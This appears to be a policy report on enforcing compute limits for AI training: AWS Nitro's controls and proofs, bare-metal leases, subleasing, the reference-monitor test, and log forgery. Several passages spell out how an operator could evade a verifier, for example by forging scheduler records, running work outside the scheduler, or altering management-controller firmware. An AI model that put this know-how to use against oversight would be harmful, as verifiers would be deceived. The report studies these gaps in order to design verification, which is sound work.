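AWS states that nobody can log in to a Nitro server, read an instance's memory or access customer data on encrypted storage. Even employees with the highest privileges must maintain servers through a fixed set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data. Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that these restrictions also apply to AWS's own system software. AWSInsider (2024) reports that AWS makes the same promise about data on GPUs and its own AI chips.

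The design makes rare faults on a customer's server harder for AWS to diagnose. Engineers cannot log in to investigate, so they have to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate test hardware.

AWS promises that its staff can't read or alter customers' data, but they can still operate the machines, including stopping them. AWS would need that power to enforce a limit on a tenant.

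AWS hired NCC Group, a security consultancy, to review these claims. Its report, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), found no gap in the design that would undermine any of the seven claims it considered. Three of these claims would also matter for an accurate record of compute use. AWS claims that the management commands always require authorisation, that the system always logs them, and that servers run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install directly.

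The review also describes limits on AWS's own operators. An employee needs a digital token to issue a management command, and each token expires quickly and works only for the machines listed in it. A quota limits how many machines the employee can affect in a given period, so that one dishonest operator could do only about as much damage as a small hardware failure. Other employees have to review changes to these permissions.

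Redford and Kuan reviewed Nitro's design, mostly by interviewing AWS engineers and reading documents that AWS supplied. They did not test any servers, and their scope excluded the cards, the firmware, the hypervisor and physical security. They could not confirm that AWS had built the system as described, so a hidden function in the firmware could have escaped the review. They also gave no assurance about later changes, whether AWS chose to make them or was forced to.

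The reviewers also excluded a general assessment of EC2's control services. This matters less for the privacy of customers' data, because they did examine the commands available on each server. It is a serious gap for a compute limit, because those services apply the quotas and decide which instances to launch.

AWS (2023) announced new service terms which state that its staff have no technical means to read, copy or change a customer's content on a Nitro instance, and that management commands always require authorisation and are always logged. Customers therefore have a legal claim to rely on as well as a technical description. These terms do not give regulators access to the logs or cover how much compute AWS sells or uses.

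### What AWS has formally proved

In June 2026 AWS released the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that keeps virtual machines isolated from each other. It runs beneath the Nitro Hypervisor and controls the tables that determine which parts of the server's memory each virtual machine can reach (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). The hypervisor can no longer access a customer's memory directly and must send a request to the engine, which checks it before acting.

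AWS's researchers used formal verification, which means they wrote a mathematical description of what the program should do and proved that the code matches it in every case the description covers. Testing can only try some of those cases. The model and proofs total about 330,000 lines, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked every step.

One part of the proof shows correctness, meaning that for each covered operation the program does what its specification requires, always finishes, and never crashes or accesses memory it should not. Another part shows integrity, meaning that an operation on one virtual machine cannot change the private state of another.

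The proof of confidentiality uses a property called noninterference. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates it with two machines that each hold one public and one private number. An observer cannot tell the machines apart if their public numbers are equal. But if a program sets the public number to 1 only when the private number has a certain value, the machines may then look different, which would reveal something about the private numbers. AWS proved that the covered operations cannot leak information in this way, except where a virtual machine is permitted to reveal it.

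These results are narrower than some of AWS's descriptions of Nitro. All Things Distributed claimed in 2020 that formal verification could prove the whole system free of bugs. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, says the new proof covers only the main operations that create, run and remove a virtual machine, and assumes that the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) work correctly. Chong, Dockins and colleagues add that it also covers some power-management and error-handling functions, but does not yet cover how the engine manages devices on PCI, the standard that usually connects servers to GPUs. The engine runs only on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor. The first of these are general-purpose machines, so the proof offers little direct assurance about the servers on which customers train large AI models.

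AWS has separately applied formal methods to the Controller's startup code. It has also proved that the code the Controller uses to read commands from the network is free of memory errors, whatever input it receives.

These proofs don't cover quotas. According to Amazon Science, the Nitro Hypervisor still creates virtual machines and allocates resources, and the engine only isolates the machines from each other. If AWS launched a thousand virtual machines for a customer whose legal limit was ten, all of the proofs would still hold. A proof about compute limits would need a specification that included the limit, the customer's identity and the customer's total usage across all servers.

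AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs, which would let them check the mathematics without relying on AWS. They would also need evidence that a particular server runs the code they inspected. AWS partly addresses this with attestation, a signed statement from hardware about the software it has loaded.

### Tenants, employees and the company

Nitro is good at protecting a tenant from other tenants and from individual AWS employees who might want to read the tenant's data. It is also good at protecting AWS from tenants who might try to take over a server, alter its firmware or keep using it after their time has run out.

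The Nitro design would be much less useful to an outside regulator trying to limit AWS itself. Amazon develops its own AI models, so a limit on developers could also apply to the company that runs the cloud. AWS designs the Nitro cards, signs their software and runs the control plane that sends them commands. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes strict checks on everyone who enters its data centers, but AWS decides who passes them.

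The safeguards against a rogue employee do not stop AWS from acting through its normal procedures. If AWS decided to raise its own quota, its staff could approve the change, and every Controller would accept the resulting commands as genuine. AWS could also change the software on the cards. It updates the cards and the hypervisor while customers' programs are running, with almost no noticeable effect. These updates let AWS fix security flaws quickly, but they also make an inspection of the software in January weak evidence of what the servers run in June.

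Other operators can buy comparable hardware, such as NVIDIA's BlueField, a network card with its own processors and operating system. An operator can configure it so that software on the main server cannot change its settings. A provider can then use it to control a tenant's network and storage, even on a bare-metal server. The server's own BMC normally handles starting and stopping, whereas Nitro puts power, network and storage control under one Controller. NVIDIA makes BlueField and supplies its firmware, but the operator decides which network rules and management programs run on it. This division could help a verifier that trusted NVIDIA to vouch for the card, although the operator would still set the limits.

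AWS Outposts comes closer to a verifier's situation, because AWS remotely manages its own servers in customers' facilities. Under AWS's terms, customers may not open or modify the equipment, which may contain tamper sensors, and must give AWS staff reasonable access to inspect it. Outposts also uses a Nitro Security Key to help protect the encrypted drive attached to the Controller.

Even so, AWS's terms for Outposts exclude any of its usual commitments that depend on AWS controlling the building, the power supply or the network. A regulator that installed its own control hardware in an AI company's data center would also lack control over these, and the company might have far more reason to tamper with the hardware than an ordinary Outposts customer.

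## Bare-metal leases and schedulers run by the customer

A customer that rents bare metal installs its own operating system and usually its own scheduler, and its staff hold the administrator rights. The customer is still the provider's tenant, but it also operates the cluster, so it can raise or remove any limit that Slurm or Kubernetes applies there.

### What changes hands

Suppose a developer leases 288 servers with eight B200 GPUs each, or 2,304 GPUs. The provider has already installed, connected and tested the servers. At hand-over, it gives the developer a set of network addresses and a way to load an operating system. The developer loads its own version of Linux, sets up login and head nodes, installs Slurm and creates accounts for its researchers. If it wants a cap of 576 GPUs per job, one of its own administrators sets the cap and can later delete it. The provider's staff have no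 account on the head node and cannot open the job history database.

Heim and colleagues explain that in a lease like this, the customer is responsible for all the software, while the provider keeps control of its network. The provider normally also controls the building, the power supply and each server's management controller, which can restart the server remotely. The table shows a typical division, although contracts vary.

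| Layer | Who usually controls it | What the provider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Provider | Power drawn by each rack or server |
| Network switches and internet links | Provider | Which servers exchange data, and how much |
| Management controller | Provider | Whether a server is on, its temperature and some hardware faults |
| Operating system and GPU driver | Customer | Very little |
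| Scheduler, quotas and job history | Customer | Nothing, unless the customer shares it |
| Models, code and data | Customer | Nothing, unless the customer shares it |

With the first three layers, the provider can take capacity away by closing a server's network port, switching the server off or refusing to renew the lease. It cannot see how the customer divides the remaining capacity among its users and jobs.

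The provider also loses its best measurements of what the chips are doing. Heim and colleagues judge that GPU utilisation readings are difficult to collect on bare metal, as are the counters that can record operations separately for each number format. Classifiers that recognise training from GPU readings have the same problem, because the customer would have to run the monitoring program and could alter its output. The provider can still measure power use and network traffic from outside the server.

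### Why customers want whole servers

Customers have good reasons to rent this way that are unrelated to avoiding limits, including performance. Modern hypervisors slow a server down much less than early ones did, but in most large training runs thousands of GPUs wait for each other after every step, so a delay on one server can hold up all the others. Engineers therefore try to remove any software that might interrupt the work. A hypervisor is also less useful to these customers because, as Heim and colleagues note, large AI workloads run on servers dedicated to one tenant.

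Customers also choose bare metal for secrecy. An ordinary hypervisor can read the memory of the virtual machines it runs, including any trained model held there, which may be worth billions of dollars. Some providers also develop AI models that compete with their customers' models. Bare metal takes the provider's software off the main processors, but a provider with physical access and control of the management controller can still attack the server in other ways.

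Customers also want to choose the operating system, GPU driver and scheduler. A developer that rents from four providers can then run the same software at all of them and move jobs between sites. Its engineers can investigate a failed run without waiting for the provider's support staff.

All these reasons apply most strongly to companies that train very large models. Compute limits are mainly meant to bind these companies, yet they are among the customers most likely to run their own scheduler.

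### Limits at delivery

Suppose a regulator sets four limits for the developer with 288 servers: no more than 2,304 GPUs in total, no job above 576 GPUs, no training run above 10^26 FLOP, and no training on biological sequence data.

The provider can enforce the first limit when it hands over the servers, by delivering no more than 288. Nothing the developer installs can add GPUs to the cluster. An inspector could also check this limit by counting the servers, without reading any logs, though the count would not include servers leased elsewhere.

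The limit on job size would normally be a setting in the developer's own scheduler. If the provider controls the network switches, it can impose a cruder limit by splitting the servers into four groups of 72 and blocking all traffic between them. No job that needs fast links could then use more than 576 GPUs, though the developer might combine the groups over the internet with training methods that exchange little data. If the lease includes the switches, the provider can't split the servers this way either.

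Total FLOP depends on how the developer uses the chips. A one-year lease of 2,304 GPUs supplies at most 20.2 million GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP in dense 16-bit arithmetic, which is below the limit of 10^26, but 1.3 × 10^26 in 8-bit arithmetic, which is above it. The provider's bill would be the same either way. Shortening the lease to nine months would keep even the 8-bit run just under the limit, but a more efficient run would still exceed it.

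The provider has even less chance of enforcing the limit deliberately. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the cluster performs 10^23 FLOP, the revoked US threshold for biological models, in a little over 13 hours. A run of that size would look the same in the provider's power records as any other night of heavy use.

Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could withhold compute until the developer proves that it has notified the government of a planned training run. This would catch a developer that had not given notice, but not one that declared a small run and then started a larger one on the same servers.

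### Three ways to rent the same GPUs

How much control a provider keeps depends on what it sells, and one company may sell several arrangements. For example, *The hyperscaler engineered for AI*, from the British AI server rental company Nscale, lists managed Kubernetes services and Slurm scheduling as well as bare metal. Nscale's bare-metal clusters come without Kubernetes or other preinstalled software so that customers can adapt them to particular workloads, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports.

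The provider of a managed scheduler installs and updates the software that starts jobs, so it could keep the highest administrator role for itself, set a cap the customer cannot lift and read the job history. Commercial services are not usually designed for this, because customers buy them to share out their own clusters and expect to set the limits themselves. CoreWeave's managed Slurm, for example, leaves customers to block logins that bypass the scheduler.

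When a customer leases bare-metal servers that connect through a provider-owned network card, the customer runs the scheduler but the provider still controls each server's connections. Oracle moved the software that manages customers' networks onto cards for this purpose, and AWS does the same in Nitro's bare-metal mode. The provider can use the cards to reliably isolate one server or a group of them, but the cards provide no information about jobs or users.

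A long lease can cover an entire cluster or building. Anthropic agreed in August 2026 to spend $45 billion on computing capacity at Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia, according to *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The campus should open in the first half of 2028. Microsoft added more than 30,000 NVIDIA chips to an existing lease at Narvik in Norway.

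| Arrangement | Who administers the scheduler | What the provider could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Managed scheduler | Provider and customer share the work | Caps on jobs and GPU-hours, if it keeps the top role |
| Bare metal with a provider's network card | Customer | Number of servers and the connections between them |
| Long lease of servers the provider runs | Usually the customer | Number of servers, and sometimes their connections |
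| Long lease of a building and its power | Customer | Total power, or access to the whole site |

The arrangements in the last two rows differ greatly, although companies may call both of them leases. If the provider runs the servers, it can switch them off one at a time. If it supplies only the building and electricity, the customer may own the management controllers and switches as well, which leaves the provider few options between doing nothing and cutting power to a large part of the site. A regulator would therefore need to check the contract to see who runs the management network.

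The size of a contract also affects whether a provider would act on violations. Nscale's contracts were worth about $103 billion in August 2026, and Anthropic's commitment made up about 44% of that. A provider that depends so heavily on one customer has a strong reason not to look for violations.

### Taking a server back

When a lease ends, the provider has to remove everything the customer left behind. Erasing the disks is not enough, because the management controller has its own firmware, and a customer with full rights on the server may be able to change it.

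Eclypsium, a firmware security company, demonstrated this in 2019 with a flaw it named Cloudborne. Its researchers rented a bare-metal server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud service, then changed a single bit in the controller's firmware and added a user account to it. They returned the server and later rented the same machine again. IBM had removed the account, but the altered firmware was still there. The change was harmless, but an attacker could have installed a back door and used it against the next customer.

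IBM rated the flaw as low severity, which Eclypsium disputed. IBM nevertheless began reinstalling the controller's firmware and changing its passwords before giving a server to another customer. Other providers use hardware to deal with the same risk. Nitro blocks customers from rewriting the firmware, and Oracle uses a separate card to reinstall it between customers.

The management controller matters for a compute limit because the provider uses it to switch servers off. A customer that took over the controller could make it ignore the shutdown command or send false temperature and power readings. The provider could still cut electricity at the rack and close the network port, so taking measurements at those points would also be safer.

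When the provider erases the disks after a lease, it also destroys any job history the customer kept on them, which makes later investigation harder. The provider still has its billing records, and perhaps its power and traffic records, but nobody can use those to reconstruct who ran which job. A regulator would have to require the customer to copy its job history before the lease ended, and would still depend on the customer to provide an honest copy.

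### Subleases

A customer that runs its own scheduler can also rent part of the cluster to someone else. Suppose a provider leases the 288 servers to a reseller, which rents 144 of them to a startup. The startup installs Kubernetes and sells computing time to a dozen AI companies.

- The provider knows the reseller's name and can measure each server's power and network traffic.
- The reseller knows the startup's name and how many servers it has.
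- The startup knows the names of the AI companies and how many GPUs each one uses.
- Each AI company knows what its jobs are for.

The reseller now has the customers' names, while the provider has the physical measurements. If the provider notices a pattern that looks like a large training run, it can ask the reseller, which has to ask the startup. Either company may refuse, reply slowly or lie. A contract can forbid subleasing or require each company in the chain to pass on its customers' names. But a sublease can appear in the reseller's own scheduler as another internal team, and the provider cannot see even that entry.

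Subleasing also weakens a limit on the number of servers delivered. A developer that rents from several resellers may not appear on any provider's customer list, so comparing those lists would not reveal how many servers it rents in total.

Large companies already rent from several providers for ordinary commercial reasons and to obtain chips they cannot buy. Benzinga's *Tencent Taps Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips Through Japan Cloud Deal* (2025) describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent gained access to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips at a data center near Osaka. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was reportedly working with a Malaysian cloud company to use Blackwell B200 chips, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*.

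### ByteDance's GPUs in Norway

ByteDance has also used B200s in Norway, through Nscale. Nscale's prospectus for a US stock market listing, filed on 18 September 2026, warned investors that the company depended on a few customers but did not name the largest. Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, traces the connection to ByteDance through a loan agreement that Nscale had filed with an earlier draft of the prospectus.

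The $105 million loan agreement was first signed in June 2025, with the Australian bank Macquarie as agent. It finances 2,304 B200 GPUs at Nscale's data center in Glomfjord, Norway, and refers to a cloud services contract between an Nscale company and Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. in Singapore. Neither the prospectus nor the loan agreement mentions ByteDance. The *Financial Times* identified Spring as a ByteDance subsidiary and reported that the arrangement was legal. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

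The filings gave the number, type and location of the chips and the name of the company that signed the contract, but not who owned that company. Nscale itself probably knew more. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Nscale had sought investors with an offering document that described a pending partnership with ByteDance. Data Centre Magazine's *Nscale Looks to Raise US$2.7bn to Build AI Infrastructure* reports that ByteDance confirmed the companies had discussed more business, but said that talk of a $2 billion contract was greatly overstated.

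In this case, the main difficulty for a limit based on ownership was getting information from the provider to outsiders. A regulator could require providers to report the owners they identify in their know-your-customer checks.

That information became more important in November 2026, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips. Nscale now has to apply for a US license to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). If the US refuses, Nscale can close the accounts or switch off the servers, regardless of who runs the scheduler.

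Cutting off ByteDance would be expensive, however. Macquarie could demand early repayment of $332 million in loans if export controls ended the contracts, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网, in *美AI芯片管制升级威胁Nscale数十亿融资扩张* (2026). Nscale says it has enough cash and could find other customers. Its business with Chinese companies has also grown, and its deals with them total about $3 billion, according to unnamed *Financial Times* sources cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). The deals are at different stages, and one would give Tencent about 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026).

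A limit based on the type of work would be harder to apply to ByteDance than one based on ownership. Nscale's 2025 offering document described customers such as ByteDance renting chips both to train AI models and to run them. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the 2,304 GPUs in Glomfjord could perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act's threshold, in about eight weeks. The same GPUs could instead be used to run models for users during those weeks. If Spring runs its own scheduler, the job history that would distinguish training from running models is in Spring's database.

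## Why software limits do not bind the operator who runs them

A provider can at least switch off the servers it leases to a developer, but no provider can do this to a developer that owns its data center. One can use a 1972 test for enforcement software to judge whether a quota can bind such a developer.

### The reference-monitor test

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Many of them would write their own programs, and one user might be a hostile agent. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's plan for defending the machine against such a user.

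The plan's central idea is the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. It compares each attempt with a table that has a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell lists what is allowed, such as reading a file but not changing it. A quota is a similar table, with accounts in the rows and numbers of GPUs in the cells.

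The software and hardware that carry out the check must meet three requirements:

- Always invoked: no program can reach a resource without passing the check.
- Tamperproof: nobody whom the check restricts can alter it.
- Verifiable: the mechanism is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended this check for most of the operating system, even when the operating system was working on a user's behalf. The check was therefore not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the check would not have met the requirements either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into it several times, though even failed attacks would not have shown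 that it had no flaws.

NIST, the US standards institute, still includes the reference monitor, with the same three requirements, in its catalog of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*.

### The same quota against a tenant and an operator

Suppose a cluster's scheduler limits one team to 64 GPUs. The result of the test depends on who wants to exceed the limit.

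| Requirement | The tenant is the adversary | The operator is the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Met, if administrators have closed every route to the GPUs except the scheduler | Not met, because staff with root access can start a program on any node |
| Tamperproof | Mostly met, because the tenant would have to steal an administrator's rights or find a flaw | Not met, because an administrator can raise the limit with one command |
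| Verifiable | Not met, because the quota depends on the scheduler, the Linux kernel and the GPU driver | Not met, and a proof would not help if the operator could replace the software |

A carefully configured quota works well against tenants in practice, although nobody can rule out an undiscovered flaw. The Linux kernel alone is many times larger than GCOS III. Operators accept this risk and repair flaws as researchers find them.

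The quota fails all three requirements against the operator, and better programming would not fix this. Anderson reasoned that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must be tamperproof and verifiable. On a GPU cluster, the exempt programs include the administrators' command line and the tools that reinstall nodes and edit the job database. An operator can alter the quota mechanism through a program or by hand, and Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) adds that nobody can guarantee a mechanism's integrity if someone can alter it in either way.

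A reference monitor limits each program to what an external authority has allowed its user to do. It was never meant to limit the operator who runs the system. In Anderson's case, the authority was the Air Force, which also had to guard the building. Anderson left physical security out of the concept and warned that software maintainers had to be trustworthy because they could leave hidden ways into the system. When a compute limit applies to the operator, the operator sets the permissions, maintains the software and guards the building.

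### Premises and conclusion

The argument against relying on an operator's own software has four premises:

1. The operator can change the limit.
2. The operator can run work outside the scheduler.
3. The operator produces the log and can make it match the log of a compliant facility.
4. The verifier has no evidence except what the operator supplies.

It follows that the operator can exceed the limit without the verifier being able to tell.

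An operator can exceed the limit by changing the quota or by bypassing the scheduler, so preventing only one of these achieves little. To hide the excess, the operator must falsify the log, and the verifier must have no other evidence. A remedy therefore has to block both routes to extra compute or make the excess visible.

The conclusion is about what an operator can do. Many operators may keep to a limit anyway, but the verifier could not tell them apart from those that do not.

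### Two facilities that send the same report

Suppose a rule forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP, which is about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation in dense 16-bit arithmetic. Two facilities, North and South, each have 20,000 H100s and report on the same 30 days. Only North complies with the rule.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs used for one training run | 8,000 | 18,000 |
| GPUs used to run a chatbot | 12,000 | 2,000 |
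| Actual training, in GPU-hours | 5.76 million | 12.96 million |
| Actual training, in FLOP | 8.2 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Reported training, in GPU-hours | 5.76 million | 5.76 million |
| Reported chatbot use, in GPU-hours | 8.64 million | 8.64 million |

South's engineers write a program that generates the job records an honest facility would have produced. The jobs total 14.4 million GPU-hours, which is what 20,000 GPUs supply in 30 days. No GPU appears in two jobs at once, and a realistic number of jobs crash. If the verifier wants a signed report, South signs it with its own key. If the verifier asks for the scheduler's source code, South provides the same unmodified software that North uses.

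To make the argument exact, suppose the two reports are identical apart from the facility's name. An inspection of the report takes the report as its input and returns "accept" or "reject". With the same input it gives the same result, so a verifier that accepts North's report must accept South's too. Random sampling does not help, because then

probability of rejecting South = probability of rejecting North

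A test that catches 90% of facilities like South would also wrongly flag 90% of facilities like North. So if the verifier believed that one facility in ten was cheating, it should believe the same after reading the report.

The verifier can make forgery harder by asking for more detail. A careless forger might, for example, list a job on a server that was away for repair. PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the US standard on fraud for auditors of public companies, treats records that do not reconcile as a possible sign of fraud, though they may also be honest mistakes. But South has realistic detail to copy because it actually runs a chatbot on 2,000 GPUs. It can put their power and temperature readings into the records of the 10,000 GPUs whose training it is hiding.

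Rahman and Tajdari state a condition for using their training classifier against an operator, which is that hardware outside the operator's control must protect the readings. They list three parts:

- The monitoring program reads the chip's counters through a path the operator cannot alter.
- A key held in hardware signs the readings, and each exchange includes a fresh value so that the operator cannot send old readings again.
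- The system checks at startup that the monitoring program and the classifier are genuine.

The reported accuracy therefore applies only to genuine readings. South could send the classifier readings from its chatbot servers all month, and the classifier would correctly label them as inference. Remote attestation could help ensure that the readings are genuine, but only in part. Alternatively, the verifier could take its own measurements outside the servers, where North and South do differ.

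### Careless, disloyal, dishonest and state-backed operators

How much this matters depends on who is likely to break the limit and why. A careless operator wants to comply but makes mistakes, like the Slurm administrator who set a cap and forgot to turn on enforcement. Software limits are very useful for this kind of operator because they prevent many accidental breaches, and a verifier can find many of the others by reading the log, since the operator has no wish to falsify it.

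A rogue employee might use the company's GPUs for a private project. The company wants to stop this as much as the verifier does, so it has reason to set up good controls. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) ranks inside users by how hard they are to find in a computer's records. Someone using a colleague's password may show up through activity at odd hours. Someone misusing their own access may show up only through unusually high total use. Someone with supervisory control is the hardest to find because they can avoid the records altogether.

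James P. Anderson Co. suggested detecting such a person through outside measurements of when the processor and memory were busy, but rated the chance of success as very weak. The chance should be better for large-scale theft on a GPU cluster, since colleagues waiting for GPUs would probably notice a thousand missing ones. The report also recommended a separate log for each major part of the machine, so that an intruder would have to take over all of them. This works against one employee but not against a company, which already controls every part.

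A company's own software can't stop it from cheating deliberately, because the company can switch off or falsify the controls that would catch its employees. The PCAOB warns auditors that managers are uniquely able to commit fraud because they can often manipulate records, order staff to help and override controls that seem to work. Several people acting together can also produce false evidence that the controls were working. The company still has to worry about its staff, its investors and the courts.

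A state-backed operator may have less to fear from courts and employees, because the government can protect it from prosecution and punish whistleblowers. Its software limits give inspectors little more than a declaration to check.

Ansari makes a similar distinction for controls built into chips. Companies would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware or license checks. Well-funded private groups could also use commercially available equipment to disturb a chip's voltage or extract its keys. A state could edit a chip's circuits in a specialised laboratory, though doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. The greater danger is that a state inserts a back door during design or manufacture, which would put it in every chip of that type. The operator of an ordinary scheduler needs none of these methods, because it already has the administrator's password.

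### Internal controls and legal pressure

Companies have long limited what their own staff can do. Separation of duties gives different people control over an activity and over the record of it. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*, which reproduces NIST guidance, explains that privileged users under audit may stop the recording or change the records, so it restricts control of the logs to a smaller group. If the scheduler team cannot change the log, no single engineer can both exceed the quota and hide having done so.

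This makes it harder for the operator to falsify the log, but mainly when the offender is an employee acting alone. Both teams usually answer to the same executives, who can instruct them to cooperate. Doing so involves more people in the deception, which makes a leak more likely.

Multi-party approval makes it harder for an operator to change a limit on its own, but an operator that runs the enforcement can still get around it. Suppose the scheduler raises a cap only if both the company and a regulator sign the request. NIST notes that one body can decide who gets access while another enforces the decision. Here the regulator shares in the decision, but the company alone enforces it. Its engineers could remove the check for the regulator's signature, or leave the cap alone and run the extra work outside the scheduler. Building shared control into the chips might prevent this, but Ansari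 classes multiparty cryptographic control as speculative, meaning a concept with no clear route to a working product.

Append-only logs address the premise about falsified records more directly. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe a log that an intruder cannot secretly rewrite. It uses a hash, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The logging machine starts with a secret key, A₀, that a trusted machine elsewhere also knows. In simplified form, the logging machine does the following for each entry j:

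1. It computes a chain value from the previous chain value and the new entry: Yⱼ = hash(Yⱼ₋₁, entryⱼ).
2. It uses the current key Aⱼ to compute an authentication code for Yⱼ, and stores the code with the entry.
3. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = hash(Aⱼ), and destroys Aⱼ.

An intruder who takes over the machine after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501 and cannot work backwards from it to the earlier keys. The trusted machine will therefore detect if any of the first 500 entries have been changed or are missing, although cryptography cannot prevent someone from deleting them.

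Schneier and Kelsey state that their logging scheme does not protect entries written after an attacker takes over the machine. An operator controls the machine before the first entry, so the log has no earlier entries for the scheme to protect. The operator could also keep the old keys instead of destroying them and later rewrite the whole chain.

A verifier can prevent later rewriting if it collects the newest chain value every hour. South could still submit false records each hour, but on 20 March it could no longer change its account of 3 March. It would have to choose its lie before learning what other evidence the verifier had or might later obtain, such as a power reading from 3 March. Append-only logs preserve only what the operator chose to write, but they are valuable alongside outside evidence.

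Whistleblowers can supply outside evidence, so the verifier need not depend entirely on the operator. Their usefulness depends partly on how many people know about a violation. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 10% for a group of 10 and 95% for a group of 300. These figures are only illustrative, because people influence each other. The group that knows may be small, since a few administrators could forge a log and the many researchers working on the training run might not know what the company had reported.

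Staff also need a way to report directly to the verifier when they suspect their own company. NIST recommends training staff to report suspected insider threats through their organization's own channels, which is sensible when the suspect is a colleague. PCAOB cautions that informants may be mistaken or have reasons to lie, so a verifier should treat a report as grounds for an inspection and not as proof.

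Legal liability changes none of the four premises. It changes the operator's incentives by making false reports punishable. How well it deters depends on the chance of detection. If a forbidden training run is worth $500 million to a company and the chance of detection is 5%, the fine has to exceed $10 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. At a 50% chance, it has to exceed $1 billion. Personal liability for executives could deter cheating at lower fines, but prosecutors would still need evidence.

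Financial regulators also rely on companies' own books, so one might object that the same argument would rule out effective financial regulation. But auditors who suspect fraud look beyond the books. PCAOB suggests that they question customers and suppliers, arrive without notice and count stock at every site on the same day. They may even check whether a stack of goods is hollow in the middle. These checks weaken the premise that the verifier has only the operator's evidence. Even so, PCAOB acknowledges that a properly performed audit can miss fraud, and that procedures that find errors may not find deliberate deception.

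### Evidence of tampering as the standard

No verifier can make thousands of servers tamperproof when the party being governed keeps them in its own building. Ansari argues that tamperproofing is unnecessary, and that controls should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and private groups and leave detectable evidence if a state interferes with its own chips. This approach is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons.

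Tamper evidence is a better standard for an operator than complete tamper resistance, because a regulator or treaty partner can respond to a violation that it detects but could not prevent. An ordinary scheduler does not meet this standard, because an administrator can raise a quota, run the job, restore the old quota and delete the record of the change, leaving nothing for an inspector to find. A broken seal on a server or a blown fuse inside a chip is much harder to undo. Tamper evidence therefore requires a physical component that the operator cannot secretly repair or replace, and an outside inspector to check it.

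The evidence may also come too late. A large cluster can finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. An inspector who visits every three months might find a broken seal two months after the run ended, when the developer already had the model and could have copied it. That evidence could still support a fine or a response under a treaty. But if the limit is meant to stop anyone from training such a model, the verifier needs to detect tampering before the run ends.

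## What software license servers and usage meters show about self-enforced limits

Software companies have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. They sell programs that run on computers the customer owns and administers, under licenses that limit how many people may use a program at once or how many processors it may run on. The customer has the same advantages over the vendor that an operator has over a verifier.

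### A floating-license server

A floating license lets anyone at a company use a program, up to a fixed number of people at a time. For example, if an engineering firm buys ten floating licenses for a simulation program, any ten employees can use it at once. Many vendors enforce these licenses with FlexNet Publisher, a licensing system from Revenera.

The firm chooses a machine to act as its license server and looks up that machine's identifier, such as the address of its network card. According to Revenera's *Using a License Server With License Files*, the firm then sends the identifier to the vendor, which normally locks the licenses to that one machine. The vendor returns a license file with contents like these:

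```
SERVER lab1 0050563a91c2 27000
VENDOR simco
FEATURE solver simco 1.0 31-dec-2027 10 SIGN="<...>"
```

The first line of the license file gives the server's name, identifier and network port. The last line allows ten people at a time to use the "solver" program until the end of 2027. According to the FlexNet guide that Synopsys distributes to its customers, the signature covers the server's identifier as well as the terms of the license. The firm may rename the server or change the port, but if it raises the limit from ten users to a hundred, the signature no longer matches.

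IBM's *How FlexNet floating licenses work* describes what happens when someone opens the program. Together with the later steps, the sequence is:

1. The program contacts the license server and requests a license.
2. The server passes the request to the vendor daemon, a small program that the vendor wrote and the firm installed.
3. The daemon checks whether any of the ten licenses are free. If so, it grants one and the program starts. If not, the program displays an error and does not start.
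4. While the program runs, it regularly exchanges a short message with the server, called a heartbeat, to confirm that they are still connected.
5. When the user closes the program, the license returns to the pool.

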